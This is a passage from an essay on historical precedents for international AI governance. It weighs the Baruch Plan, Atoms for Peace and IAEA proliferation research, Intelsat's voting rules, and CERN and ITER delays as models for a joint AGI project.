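The talks did not slow either country's weapons programme. The number of atomic bombs grew from under 20 in 1947 to over 100 in 1949 and over 10,000 by 1959. Electricity, the peaceful use of atomic energy that people most wanted, came well after the most dangerous uses. No country connected a nuclear power station to its grid until 1954, nine years after the bombing of Hiroshima and two years after the first hydrogen bomb.

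Zaidi and Dafoe still find some encouragement in the episode, because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Proposals that normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is alarming enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But support for them may be shallow or cynical, and policy more often results from a muddle of short-term aims than from a grand strategy.

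They think AI is a harder case in several ways, because private companies develop it, its accidents are harder to picture than an explosion, and verification is more difficult. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas more capable AI may always be worth having. But they also think that today's great powers know more about each other than those of 1946 did, and that their interests are less completely opposed.

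### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries with nuclear technology would help others use it peacefully, under an international agency that guarded against military use. If this worked, many countries would get nuclear power without acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957 and still both promotes peaceful uses and guards against military ones.

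India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Political scientists have since tried to find out whether this serious failure of civilian nuclear cooperation was typical.

For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements in which one country promised another civilian nuclear help. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. In his later book *Atomic Assistance*, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, Fuhrmann argues that suppliers offered help to gain allies, influence or oil, and inadvertently spread weapons. His cases include American help to Iran, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq.

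A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign such agreements, so the help may not have caused the programmes. Bluth, Kroenig and two other critics replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's research links the spread of weapons to "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs or the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. If that is the main problem, suppliers could safely share much else.

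Miller tested whether nuclear power, rather than nuclear help in general, leads to weapons. Across all countries from 1954 to 2000, those with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25% for those without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher rate, at 0.51% against 0.20%. Both comparisons are imprecise because the percentages imply only 15 new weapons programmes in total. One began in a country with a working reactor, and about three more in countries still building their first.

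Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for differences such as wealth, industry, alliances and recent conflicts. None showed that nuclear power had a clear effect on whether countries sought weapons, and seven of the nine estimates suggested that it slightly reduced the risk. Among the models that allowed for wealth and industry, the one least favourable to his view gave countries with a power programme 40% higher odds of seeking weapons. Having an industrial economy multiplied the odds by about seven. He admits that with so few cases, the tests could miss a real effect.

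The results on whether countries completed a bomb are even more fragile. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while running a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it as having a power programme changes the result to five of ten against two of seven.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started to build a power reactor. Miller thinks a real power programme attracts inspectors and spies, and makes a country dependent on imports that others can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel for the most common kind of reactor. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology without a power programme.

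The IAEA's help may have done some harm. Miller cites a study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if the agency had given them technical aid on the *fuel cycle*, the steps for making and processing nuclear fuel. The agency's inspectors have been more effective as part of a wider effort. In the 1970s, the United States wholly or partly stopped exports of enrichment and plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured stricter safeguards on those exports.

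There is some evidence that governments changed the order of nuclear development. Miller lists 28 countries that started or inherited a nuclear power programme and had not pursued weapons by 2009. Seven of them inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished one, which leaves 17 that built working reactors without pursuing weapons. It is hard to know how much credit the IAEA deserves, since some of these countries had nuclear-armed allies and others may never have wanted a bomb.

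The comparison suggests that an AI project should offer outsiders finished services but not the technology behind them. Letting a country use a model on the project's servers is like selling it reactor fuel, because the supplier can monitor use and cut off supply, whereas giving it the model's weights is closer to giving it an enrichment plant.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his AGI project, changed the order in which two technologies arrived, although neither was dangerous. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this happened. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T announced plans for a network of medium-altitude satellites, which engineers understood fairly well. The network would mostly have served the busy routes between rich countries, but the US government also wanted to reach poorer countries,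 for influence in the Cold War. It therefore preferred *geostationary* satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need much cheaper ground stations. AT&T's network would probably have been ready sooner, but the government got its preferred design through Intelsat.

Intelsat also formed quickly. President Kennedy announced the plan in May 1961, Congress created a company called COMSAT to carry it out in August 1962, and the United States and its allies signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The first satellite launched in April 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969. The negotiations were fast partly because the United States invited few countries and promised to renegotiate later.

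The interim terms secured American control. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American share of the votes as 61.0%. Forethought gives 60.1%, but only the treaty's figure makes the shares add up to 100%. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

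Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points beyond the American vote, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. But if members could not agree on a budget, a contract or a launch within 60 days, 8.5 points were enough, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. That suits an organisation that needs to act quickly, but one meant to pause when its members have doubts would need a rule that stops work unless enough of them agree to continue.

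Intelsat's members hoped to have permanent terms in force by January 1970, but these took effect only in February 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) barred any member of the governing board from casting more than 40% of the votes. Most major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four members. Each member country also had one vote in a separate assembly. COMSAT gave up managing the system by 1979, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

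The United States accepted weaker terms because everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink. With AGI, its lead could easily grow instead. MacAskill's draft treaty in Forethought's note would also begin with interim terms, and replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI gave the United States a decisive lead, its allies would ask for a larger share of control when they had the least bargaining power. They would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI arrives.

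Intelsat never had to stop anybody from developing a dangerous technology. The dangerous part of a satellite system was the rocket, which could also carry a nuclear warhead, and Intelsat left rockets out. Its contractors had to share their inventions with all members, except for anything to do with launchers. Armed forces built their own secret satellites. Intelsat also didn't need Soviet cooperation, and the rival network that the Soviet Union launched in 1971 stayed small. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that allies will join an American-led project on unequal terms, but little evidence that they could make the United States pause.

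### CERN and ITER

Joint research can be quick or slow. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and five years later its new particle accelerator was briefly the world's most powerful. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, took 14 years to go from approval in 1994 to its first run in September 2008. An electrical fault damaged it nine days later, and it did not run again until November 2009. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. The publishing requirement would be a poor model for a project with dangerous secrets.

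ITER is a warning that international projects can run many years late. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it in France, to show that nuclear fusion can release much more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. They planned to switch it on in 2016, then moved the date to 2025. In 2024, ITER's managers presented a schedule in which research starts in 2034. The machine will be more complete by then than the one planned for 2025, so the latest delay is not quite as bad as it looks. Experiments with the fuel that should produce large amounts of energy have slipped from 2035 to 2039.

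Some of the causes would have troubled any project. Nobody had built such a machine before, and the pandemic closed factories. Engineers found cracks in cooling pipes, and the edges of some reactor vessel sections did not match the design closely enough to weld. The way the members share the work made things worse. They contribute mostly parts instead of money so that their own industries learn to make them. Europe and South Korea, for example, each make sections of the same vessel. When one member is late or makes a mistake, the others have to wait.

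This kind of delay also slows safety work, and can lengthen the time a dangerous capability exists without a safeguard. Suppose an AI project would need four years to develop the capability and five to develop the safeguard. If bureaucracy doubles the time all this work takes, the capability arrives after eight years and the safeguard after ten, so the gap grows from one year to two. If it delays only the capability work, the safeguard arrives three years before the capability. A joint project should therefore leave capability work to its slow-moving committees and pay independent laboratories to do much of the safety research.

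At ITER, a regulator also delayed one risky step while other work continued. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let engineers start welding the vessel together until they had answered its safety questions. Welding would have made mistakes much harder to correct. The members had to accept the decision because they had agreed to follow French nuclear safety law. An AI project could similarly let an outside regulator forbid a training run while the project's safety research continued.

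ITER has no power over its competitors, and several private companies hope to get useful energy from fusion before it does. That is probably good for the world, since fusion power is fairly safe. A joint AI project that was equally slow and could not restrain outsiders would fall behind them.

### How much so few cases can support

Only the 1946 plan would have reserved a dangerous technology for an international body. It never came into force, so nobody knows how well such a body would work. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation and warn against relying mainly on its outcome, which one large shock could have changed. They think the details of how people made decisions are more informative.

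One failure is also weak evidence about the chance of success. Someone who initially thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and then saw one attempt fail, should still give the next attempt a one-in-three chance. That number shouldn't be used for planning, but it shows that one failure is far from proof that joint control is impossible.

People also draw lessons from the Baruch Plan's failure that suit their own purposes. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and argues for AI agreements that make giving it up easier. When Congress published the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* in the 1970s, the committee hoped the lessons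 of the failure would help American negotiators limit Soviet missiles.

The choice of cases is just as selective. MacAskill picked Intelsat, which was fast, led by the United States and successful, although he and his co-author Rose Hadshar claim only that it should be considered alongside the usual models. A fairer sample would include every serious proposal for joint control of a technology, even those that governments dropped early. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the campaigns to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945 the next best comparison, but they rarely come up in the debate about AI. Miller's study of nuclear power comes closest to a proper sample because he counted countries that never sought a bomb as well as those that did, but even his main comparison depends on about 15 decisions.
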